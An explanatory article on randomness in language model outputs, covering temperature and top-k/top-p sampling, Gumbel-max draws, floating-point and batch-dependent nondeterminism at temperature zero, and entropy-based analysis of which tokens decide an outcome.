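# Sampling randomness and inference nondeterminism in explaining language model outputs

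## What decides which words a language model produces?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the network and the software around it produce a response to a user's prompt. The same prompt sent twice will usually produce two different responses. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, which engineers call sampling randomness. Some of it comes from rounding in the servers' arithmetic, a form of inference nondeterminism ("inference" means running a trained model). Occasionally the cause is a fault. The distinction between these causes matters to people who have to explain a response, reproduce it for an audit, or judge from it how the model tends to behave.

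Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model produces a response in a loop. The model's neural network takes the prompt and any tokens already in the response, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens or more. A separate piece of software, the sampler, selects one token at random according to those probabilities. The system adds that token to the text and feeds the result back into the network. The loop repeats until the sampler selects a special token that marks the end of the response. The loop never changes earlier tokens, so each selected token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

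Unlike most language models, masked diffusion models fill in blanks in a text instead of only adding the next token. The same kind of random draw can still fill each blank, and *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) bases its analysis on that assumption.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) starts from this formula. If a response has 200 tokens and each had a 90 percent chance of being chosen, the probability of that exact response was less than one in a billion. The exact wording of a long answer is nearly always improbable, so a low probability alone doesn't show that anything unusual happened.

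### From scores to probabilities

The network's immediate product is a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula with the name softmax turns logits into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit $z_i$ it reads

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the operator or the user sets.

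Suppose that the text so far is "The soup was" and, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary holds only *hot*, *cold* and *green*, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the total gives about 57, 35 and 8 percent. Other temperatures spread the same logits differently:

| Temperature | *hot* | *cold* | *green* |
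|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave the table unchanged. The gap of 0.5 between *hot* and *cold* makes *hot* 1.65 times as likely at temperature 1, 2.72 times at 0.5 and 1.28 times at 2. Temperature never changes the ranking. As it falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as it rises without bound, all tokens become equally likely (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*).

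A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so in practice that setting switches to greedy decoding instead, which always takes the token with the highest logit. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, uses greedy decoding whenever the temperature is below 0.00001.

Operators often exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and discards the rest. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In both methods, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the soup example, setting *k* to 2 removes *green* and raises *hot* and *cold* to 62 and 38 percent. Setting *p* to 0.9 has the same effect at temperature 1, where *hot* and *cold* together hold 92 percent of the probability.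 At temperature 2 they hold only 83 percent, so *green* stays in if the software applies the temperature before the top-p cutoff.

The case for cutting off the tail comes from work on older models. Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, a small model by present standards, drifted into incoherence. They blamed the tail, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. Searching for the most probable text instead produced the same phrases repeatedly. These measurements cover only GPT-2, so they don't establish how prone newer models are to either problem, but they help to explain why generation software came to combine a random draw with a cut-off. The same paper also argued for top-p over top-k, because the number of suitable next words varies from dozens in some contexts to one or two in others,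 and a fixed *k* will be too small or too large for some of them.

A production sampler also adjusts the logits before applying the temperature. According to vLLM's documentation, its sampler first removes tokens that the operator has ruled out and applies any fixed bonus or handicap for particular tokens. It then applies penalties that discourage repetition, followed by the temperature, top-k and top-p, and finally draws a token. The adjustments before the temperature can change which token ranks first, so they affect greedy decoding as well, whereas temperature, top-k and top-p cannot change the top-ranked token.

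By default, vLLM reports token probabilities computed from the raw logits, before it applies penalties and temperature, which could mislead an investigator. An operator who ran the soup example at temperature 0.5 would see 57 percent next to *hot*, although the sampler had drawn it with a probability of 72 percent.

### How a computer makes the draw

Computers get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always yields the same sequence. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the sampling stage as deterministic once the seed is fixed, because the sampler selects the same token when given the same logits and seed.

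How seeds are handled depends on the software. vLLM gives each request that has a seed its own random number generator, while the other requests draw from a shared stream of random numbers. In one of its code paths for AMD chips, requests without seeds that run in the same batch (the group that a server processes together) share a single set of random numbers. Two copies of a prompt sent at the same moment would then not be sampled independently.

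The simplest way to turn random numbers into a token is inverse-transform sampling, which Huijben and colleagues picture as a row of boxes laid end to end, each as wide as its token's probability. The generator supplies one number between 0 and 1, and the token whose box contains that number is chosen. In the soup example at temperature 1, *hot* covers 0 to 0.574, *cold* covers 0.574 to 0.922, and *green* covers the rest, so a random number of 0.60 gives *cold*. The order of the boxes is arbitrary and usually follows the order of the vocabulary. Changing it leaves each token's probability the same but can change which token a given random number selects. If *green* came first and *hot* second, *hot* would cover 0.078 to 0.652, and the same 0.60 would give *hot*.

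In the Gumbel-max trick, the sampler draws a separate random number *U* between 0 and 1 for every token and converts it into noise with the formula $G = -\log(-\log U)$. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution. The sampler adds the noise to the token's log-probability and selects the token with the largest total. It would select the same token using logits divided by the temperature, because these differ from the log-probabilities by the same constant for every token. If the random numbers for *hot*, *cold* and *green* are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise values are 0.09, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding the logits at temperature 1 gives totals of 2.09, 3.00 and 0.37, so the sampler selects *cold*, although *hot* has the higher logit.

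Huijben and colleagues use a poster session at a conference to explain why this procedure gives *cold* exactly its 35 percent. Students arrive at the poster at an average rate of 8 an hour and professors at 2 an hour, independently of each other, so the first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8+2), or 80 percent. Gumbel-max works the same way, with tokens as the visitors. Each token's arrival rate is the exponential of its logit, which makes the rates 7.39, 4.48 and 1, and *cold* arrives first with probability 4.48/12.87, or 35 percent. The negative logarithm of a token's arrival time is its logit plus Gumbel noise, so the token that arrives first is the one with the largest sum.

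In this view, temperature scales the noise. Karvonen and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the noise by *T* instead of dividing the logits by *T*, which gives the same probabilities. With the noise from the example, *cold* still has the highest total at temperature 0.5, but at 0.3 *hot* leads by 2.03 to 1.95. At zero there is no noise, so the model always produces the word with the highest logit.

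Inverse-transform sampling needs only one random number to choose each token, but it requires normalised probabilities and their running totals. Gumbel-max can skip the normalisation, but it needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary each time it chooses one. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern inference engines, including vLLM, use Gumbel-max because it runs faster on graphics processors, while Hugging Face's popular library uses the inverse transform.

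Gumbel-max also separates the random part of a generation from the rest. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on generating variants of student writing, stores this noise and reuses it with a changed input. For a single output, the choice of method doesn't affect how likely each token was, but it matters when asking what the model would have produced from a different prompt, because the two methods respond differently when the probabilities change and the random numbers stay the same. In *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026), a preprint from a commercial computing network, small changes in the probabilities changed the selected token less than half as often under Gumbel-max as under the other method.

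### Four kinds of cause

The causes of a particular output fall into four kinds: the distribution, the draw, rounding and faults.

At each step, the distribution depends on the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the text so far, and settings such as temperature and repetition penalties. The prompt usually includes operator instructions hidden from the user. Several parties therefore share responsibility for the distribution. The developer trained the weights, the operator chose most of the settings and wrote part of the prompt, and the user wrote the rest of the prompt.

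Chatzi and colleagues write the sampler as a function of two inputs, the next-token distribution and a noise value that is independent of the prompt and supplies the randomness in the draw. Fixing the seed makes the noise repeatable but doesn't connect it to anything in the text or the weights, so a seeded draw is still chance for the purposes of explanation.

Computers round numbers because they keep only a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the last digits of a logit can vary with how busy the server is. A fault is an unintended error in the serving system. Anthropic disclosed one such bug in 2025. According to Karvonen and colleagues, for weeks it kept the sampler from selecting the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

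Each word is drawn at random, but how often a word appears across runs still reveals something about the model. Suppose a shop's AI assistant offers a refund in 30 percent of runs when given a certain complaint. The draw explains why one run produced the refund and another didn't, but it doesn't explain the 30 percent rate. In Gumbel-max sampling, every token's noise comes from the same distribution, whatever the prompt, so over many runs the noise favours no word over any other. If one word appears more often than another in the same place, the cause is their logits or what the settings did to them. If a second model with the same sampler offered the refund once in a thousand runs, the difference between the two rates would come entirely from the models' distributions.

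A 30 percent tendency is as much a fact about the model as a 100 percent tendency. A tendency to behave in a certain way in given circumstances is usually called a disposition, and it can be expressed as a probability over repeated runs. The circumstances include the sampling settings. With the same logits, *cold* has a probability of 35 percent at temperature 1 and 27 percent at 0.5, so a figure is incomplete without its prompt and settings.

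Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it also hides part of the distribution. At temperature zero, the model always outputs "hot" for the soup, whether that word has a narrow lead or a probability of 99 percent. Someone who tested the model only at this setting could not distinguish these cases and would never see the answer that a third of users get at temperature 1.

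## Why can the same prompt give different answers at temperature zero?

At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, so identical logits always give the same token. The same prompt can still produce different texts because rounding makes the logits differ very slightly between runs. These differences are usually far too small to change which token is chosen. But when two tokens have almost equal logits, rounding can decide which ranks first, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

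### Addition that depends on its order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Horace He's article for Thinking Machines, from September 2025, shows the consequence with three-digit decimals. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1250 and drops the rest. What it drops depends on which numbers it adds first. The same three numbers can therefore give two different totals:

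$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the upper line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 falls below its last digit and is lost. In the lower line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that, unlike in ordinary addition, the grouping of the terms can change the result. Thinking Machines shuffled and added eight numbers whose true sum is zero, and repeated this 10,000 times. They got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

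A language model computes its logits through many layers of long sums, usually in short number formats to save memory and time. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, including 23 for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, with 10 and 7 for the fraction, respectively. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The totals agree in FP32 but differ in the last bit in BF16, a standard format for running language models.

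### Why the order changes between requests

A common explanation is based on how graphics processors (GPUs) run thousands of small computations, or threads, at the same time. If the chip added each thread's result to a total as it arrived, the order of addition would depend on which thread finished first. Yuan and colleagues give this account when they describe the order as "determined by thread scheduling".

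Thinking Machines disputes this explanation. Some GPU programs add results in order of arrival, but those that turn a text into logits almost never do. Instead, they split a long sum into parts and combine the parts in a fixed order. In the article's example, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time. An inference server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce the same logits.

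Later experiments support this correction. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a model twice by itself before testing the effect of other requests, and the top-ranked token never changed between the two runs. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, also got identical outputs from repeated runs in a single number format. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues do not depend on the thread explanation, because the team deliberately changed the hardware and batch size, and both change the order of addition whether or not threads race each other.

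On a working server, the batch of requests changes, and GPU programs divide up the sums according to the batch's shape. With many requests, each core of the chip can compute whole sums from start to finish. With few requests, that would leave most cores idle, so the program splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial results at the end, which groups the same numbers differently.

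Other requests in the same batch can change a request's numerical result, although mathematically they should have no effect. When Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a block of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed. A program is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on the batch. Most fast GPU programs are not batch-invariant.

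The output can also depend on how the server computes attention, the operation in which the model weighs earlier tokens against each other. A server may process a long prompt in several pieces or reuse stored results for its opening, and either choice can regroup the sums. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the program that computes attention, and the text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

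The load on a public service varies from moment to moment, and users can neither see nor control it. The operator can repeat the computation, but a user cannot, because the result also depends on other users' requests. Thinking Machines notes that servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

These differences can be avoided even with floating-point arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same computation through Apple's graphics software, Metal, and got identical bits whatever the batch. On an NVIDIA chip, their batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same order for all three sizes. "Noise" is therefore a slightly misleading word for these differences, because the server switches between a small number of fixed calculations and only the traffic that determines which one a request gets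 is random.

### When a small shift changes a word

The top-two gap is the difference between the two highest logits at a step. In the soup example, it is the 0.5 between *hot* and *cold*. A token flip is a change in the top-ranked token caused by rounding alone. Du and colleagues state that this happens exactly when rounding raises another token's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap between them. If rounding lowered *hot* by 0.03 and raised *cold* by 0.03, the gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.44 and the model would still output "hot". If the original gap had been 0.05, the same rounding would have made the model output "cold".

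Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often this happens. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on existing texts of fixed length and recorded its logits at 32,640 positions, first with each text alone and then in a batch of 32. In FP16, the top-ranked token changed at 62 positions (0.19 percent). All 62 were among the 1,405 positions (about 4 percent) where the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05, so fewer than one in twenty of these near-ties flipped.

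They also tested nine possible influences on the size of the shift, including the batch size, the position in the text and the model's uncertainty. Only the number format had a large effect. A comparison of three formats on one type of chip gave these results:

| Number format | Bits for the fraction | Smallest shift in the gap | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
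| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

The smallest shift in BF16 is exactly 8 times that in FP16, which is 8,192 times that in FP32. These ratios are 2^3 and 2^13, and the exponents are the differences in fraction bits between the formats. The shifts match the spacing between neighbouring numbers. Between 8 and 16, for example, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so a logit in that range moves by at least 0.0625 or not at all. In both 16-bit formats, the gap did not move at about half of the positions. The coarse spacing also makes exact ties common. Of 59 prompts on which Du and colleagues saw BF16 and FP16 produce different texts, 30 had two tokens exactly tied where the texts first differed.

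The limit of 0.05 applies only to that one model reading fixed texts in FP16. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty let fine-tuned versions of the model generate answers in BF16, the median gap at a flip was 0.125, and a few flips occurred at gaps above 0.5. Their work is a single preprint that relies mostly on very small models. They found flip rates of 1.04 and 0.42 percent in two models with 7 billion parameters, but they call these figures indicative. They had compressed those models' weights to 4 bits, which changes the arithmetic.

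Results from somewhat larger models fall in the same range. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared greedy generation in batches of different sizes for five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics and programming tasks, between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens changed, counting only the tokens before two texts diverged. In four of the five models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates.

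A test can also miss the effect by accident, because at some combinations of text length and batch size the software happens to add numbers in the same order as it does for a single request. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no shifts in 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, so an engineer who tested only that length would conclude that the system was fully repeatable. With 384-token texts, they found no shifts in a batch of 32, but more than half of the positions shifted in batches of 8 and 16. A published flip rate therefore means little without the text length and batch size.

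### From one flip to a different text

Even a flip rate below one percent can make a flip likely over a whole response, because every token could flip. If each token has a 0.5 percent chance of flipping, a 200-token response has only a 37 percent chance of containing no flips (0.995 to the power of 200), and a response of several thousand tokens will almost certainly contain one. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested this kind of calculation on differences between chips. They predicted the share of diverging answers from the distribution of gaps and the size of the shifts, and their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured share. An error of that size is not surprising, because the formula treats tokens as independent.

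Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant programs, which run more slowly, all 1,000 responses were identical.

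Both continuations are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. At temperature zero, the 992 to 8 split reflects how often the server's batches led to one calculation or the other, not the model's probabilities for the two tokens. Different traffic could have given 600 to 400 with the same model and prompt. The output normally flips only when two tokens are nearly tied, so these two probably had similar probabilities, and random sampling would then have produced a much more even split.

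Chu and colleagues found no sign that small errors accumulate as a response gets longer, which is how Yuan and colleagues explain the text eventually taking another path. They compared the intermediate results that a model stores for every token between a batched run and a reference run. The deviation stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped by a factor of between 12 and 82, depending on the model and on which stored values they compared, because the model was processing different words from that point. This evidence suggests that long answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, and that the rounding error is no larger at token 2,000 than at token 20.

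Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write long chains of thought before they answer and because near-ties between possible next tokens are more common in them. Du and colleagues found that near-ties were 1.7 times as frequent in reasoning models as in instruction-tuned models of the same size.

### How far results move

The fullest study of the practical effect is *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Yuan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. With greedy decoding, all 12 configurations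 should have produced the same answers.

The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. The figures are the standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points, and response length, in tokens, across the 12 configurations.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
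| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The abstract's figures of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length are standard deviations, so the gaps between the most extreme configurations were larger. Readers could easily mistake the figures for those gaps.

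However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points and a deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although its responses were hardly more stable than on AIME'24. Over 90 percent of the MATH500 problems produced diverging responses in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

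Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one point where the outputs diverged. In one configuration, the model gave *know* 49.75 percent and *have* 43.91 percent. In another, *have* led with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for *know*. The gap in logits shrank from 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step may account for the whole change.

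A model's score can stay almost the same even when individual answers change. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same chip in BF16 and in FP16, and between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the task. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16. It solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so changing the format changed the outcome on 19 problems but the score by only one. Another model, which solved 66 percent of the problems, switched between right and wrong on only 2 percent of them.

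Different wording often leads to the same result, too. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 41 percent of the texts were identical in the two formats and 58 percent gave the same final number. In a programming test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the code behaved the same way on 97.6 percent of the problems, although only 26.2 percent of the texts matched token for token. Counting distinct texts therefore overstates how often rounding makes a difference that matters to a reader. However, Du and colleagues found digits among the flipped tokens eight times as often as expected from their share of the text, and in a mathematics problem a changed digit can easily change the answer.

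### Rounding under random sampling

Rounding also affects outputs at higher temperatures, but sampling causes much more of the variation there. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities shift when a model runs the same prompt alongside different sets of other prompts. They found noticeable shifts for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller ones near 0 and 1. This is expected from the softmax formula, because a small change in a logit changes a probability most when that probability is near one half.

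In the soup example at temperature 1, raising the logit of *hot* by 0.06 raises its probability from 57.4 to 58.9 percent. With inverse-transform sampling, the boundary between *hot* and *cold* moves by the same amount, so the selected word changes only if the random number falls between the old and new boundaries, which happens in 1.5 percent of draws. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same text either. Without a fixed seed, the effect can't be distinguished from the ordinary differences between draws.

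Yuan and colleagues tested random sampling at temperature 0.7. They averaged each model's accuracy over repeated runs and compared the averages across six configurations. In BF16, the averages on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem, and 0.2 to 0.9 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues conclude that numerical precision adds variance beyond the intended randomness, so evaluations in BF16 may need more runs.

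The results only weakly support that conclusion. If each of the 480 answers from sixteen runs of 30 problems independently had a 50% chance of being correct, random sampling alone would give the average accuracy a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, more than any configuration effect in the study. With 64 runs, one model even varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small set of problems.

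For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the spread in FP32 was exactly zero, so its runs apparently repeated the same random numbers. If so, the 0.7-point spread in BF16 with 16 runs comes from rounding. When rounding changes a word early in a response, the effect is much like that of a new seed, because everything after that word amounts to a fresh sample. Rounding would then change which samples a researcher gets without widening the range they come from.

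### Different chips and mixtures of experts

Large services often run one model on several kinds of chip. Cooper and colleagues compared three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of problems. With greedy decoding in BF16, 31 to 100 percent of the problems produced different texts on at least two of the chips. Repeated runs on a single chip also differed in up to 25 percent of comparisons, which Cooper and colleagues attribute to changes in batch composition.

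Chips from different generations produce different results partly because the software selects different programs for each generation, and these may add numbers in a different order. The circuits that multiply matrices also round their intermediate results in ways that vary between generations and that NVIDIA does not document. Two chips could therefore produce different results even if they added everything in the same order.

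The study also measured how common near-ties are. Across 2.6 million generated tokens, the median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so at a typical position rounding could not change the word. About 1 percent of positions had a gap below 0.1, and roughly one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. Moving from one chip to another in BF16 typically shifted the gap by 0.06. Where the texts first diverged, the median gap was 0.125, the same as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found for changes in batch size.

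Below a gap of 0.1, the number of near-ties falls in proportion to the gap, so ten times the precision leads to about a tenth as many flips. Yuan and colleagues got nearly perfect agreement with FP32 because its errors are thousands of times smaller, but at any finite precision a flip would still occur given enough tokens.

Cooper and colleagues also found differences caused by a change in the prompt itself. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date into the hidden instructions, so when a set of tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts before and after. Up to 37.6 percent of texts differed in a comparison that otherwise showed no divergence. They solved the problem by using a fixed date. Anyone who sees two answers to "the same prompt" should first check that the complete input, including the parts users don't see, was the same.

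Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which rounding can change the result in a second way. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router scores them and activates only the best few for each token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is activated. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training such models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another. Different weights then process the token, so the logits can change by much more than they would from ordinary rounding.

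*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often these switches occur in a model with 24 layers. A training program and an inference program running the same model chose different experts in an average of 3.69 layers per token, and chose the same experts in all 24 layers for only 8 percent of tokens. Among tokens with the same experts in every layer, 4.5 percent of the logit shifts exceeded 0.5, compared with 18.5 percent among tokens with different experts in at least seven layers. The two programs differ more from each other than two batches on one server do, so these figures can't be applied to everyday serving. They do show that the small shifts measured on models without experts may understate the shifts in mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test.

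### Models behind a commercial interface

People who use a model over the internet can't observe the batch, the chip or the software, so they can only count differences between outputs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and found that distinct outputs amounted to about 24 percent of the runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9 percent for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. The comparison shows roughly how much variation the random draw adds. It can't show that rounding caused the differences at temperature zero, because a provider may also have used different versions of its software to serve the requests.

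Providers don't promise identical outputs. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". Some services ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, cites DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which accepts a temperature value without an error message but doesn't apply it. The experimenter sent one prompt twice with the temperature set to zero. Both final answers were correct, but the derivations differed token by token. A user who requests greedy decoding from such a service gets ordinary random sampling, which is enough to explain the differences without floating-point arithmetic.

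The effects of different settings between inference programs can also be mistaken for rounding effects. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference programs, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Part of that difference came from default settings that an operator could have corrected.

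### What an investigator can infer from a flip

An investigator who gets two different answers from greedy decoding, and has confirmed that the inputs were identical, can check the logits at the first token where the answers differ. If rounding caused the split, they will normally show a near-tie. In that case, neither the prompt nor the training offers an interesting explanation for why the model output "have" instead of "know", because it gave both words almost equal scores in both runs. At temperature 1, it would have chosen each of them nearly half the time.

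In the models without experts that Cooper and colleagues and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, flips in BF16 typically happened at gaps around 0.125, and the largest gap at a flip in the second study was 0.875. If the top token led by 5 in one run and lost in the other, the investigator should suspect a different prompt, a different model version or a fault. A large gap doesn't prove one of these causes, though. In one reasoning model that Chu and colleagues tested, the replacement token ranked outside the top 50 in about 10 percent of flips, which doesn't look like a near-tie, and a switch of experts could also produce larger jumps.

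The near-tie applies only to the word where the two runs diverge. Two words can be almost equally probable and still lead to very different answers, as in the 19 mathematics problems that changed between right and wrong. The investigator can say that rounding determined which word was chosen and that the model gave both words about the same probability. Two greedy runs are not enough to establish how probable the wrong answer was from the start, or how much that word contributed to it.

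## Where in a response did chance decide the outcome?

Researchers can measure how much one word contributed to an outcome by generating the rest of the response many times from just before the word and many times from just after it, then comparing how often the outcome occurs. Chance affects the wording of almost every response but changes the substance much less often, so an investigator first has to separate differences in substance from differences in wording.

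### How improbable was this text?

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability with which the sampler drew it. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the soup example at temperature 1, drawing *hot* has a surprisal of 0.56 nats, *cold* 1.06 and *green* 2.56. A token that was certain to appear has a surprisal of zero.

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that the sampler could draw at a step, weighted by their probabilities:

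$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the soup this gives 0.88 nats. Entropy describes the distribution before the draw, whereas surprisal describes the token that came out of it.

Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add up. If 200 tokens have an average surprisal of 0.3 nats, the total is 60 nats and the probability of that exact text is $e^{-60}$, or about 1 in 10^26. Yet 95 percent of the responses to the same prompt might contain the same advice in other words. If every text has one meaning, the total splits into two parts:

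$$-\log p(\text{text}) = -\log p(\text{meaning}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The advice, which appears in 95 percent of runs, accounts for 0.05 of the 60 nats (minus the logarithm of 0.95), and the choice of words accounts for the other 59.95. Advice that appears in only 5 percent of runs would account for 3 nats. An investigator could not tell from the total alone whether the advice was common or rare, so the wording and the substance need separate explanations. The model and the prompt explain the common advice almost completely, while the exact words are largely the result of the random draws.

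To study the substance of outputs, an investigator needs a rule that groups them by meaning. For a multiple-choice question, the final letter is enough. For longer texts, researchers often have a second language model label each response, or they compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The rule affects the result. Grouping a shop assistant's replies by refund amount, rather than only by whether they offer a refund, creates more groups and leaves more of the outcome to chance.

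When answers are short, an investigator can calculate their probabilities without sampling. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities of each candidate answer, including the marker that ends it, so that long and short answers are comparable. One of its experiments shows that the sampler can produce a false answer even when the model gives the true answer a higher probability, so someone who saw only that output would misjudge which answer the model favours.

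### A minority of uncertain tokens

Chance has almost no effect on the choice of most tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated at temperature 1 on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats. At that level, in a choice between two tokens, the likelier one has a probability of about 99.9 percent. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672 nats, roughly that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

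The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that link parts of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks. They tested this idea by giving forks their own temperature. Lowering it reduced the model's scores much more than lowering the temperature of all the other tokens did. Variety at forks therefore helps the model solve problems on average, but this doesn't mean that any particular fork decided an answer.

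Chance can decide an outcome at a token only if the sampler has real alternatives there and they lead to different outcomes. Entropy measures only the first condition. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely, so entropy is high even though the choice hardly matters. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens used to plan a solution. Most of them had high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of all high-entropy tokens were used for planning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this work and finds no consensus on what entropy captures in a reasoning text.

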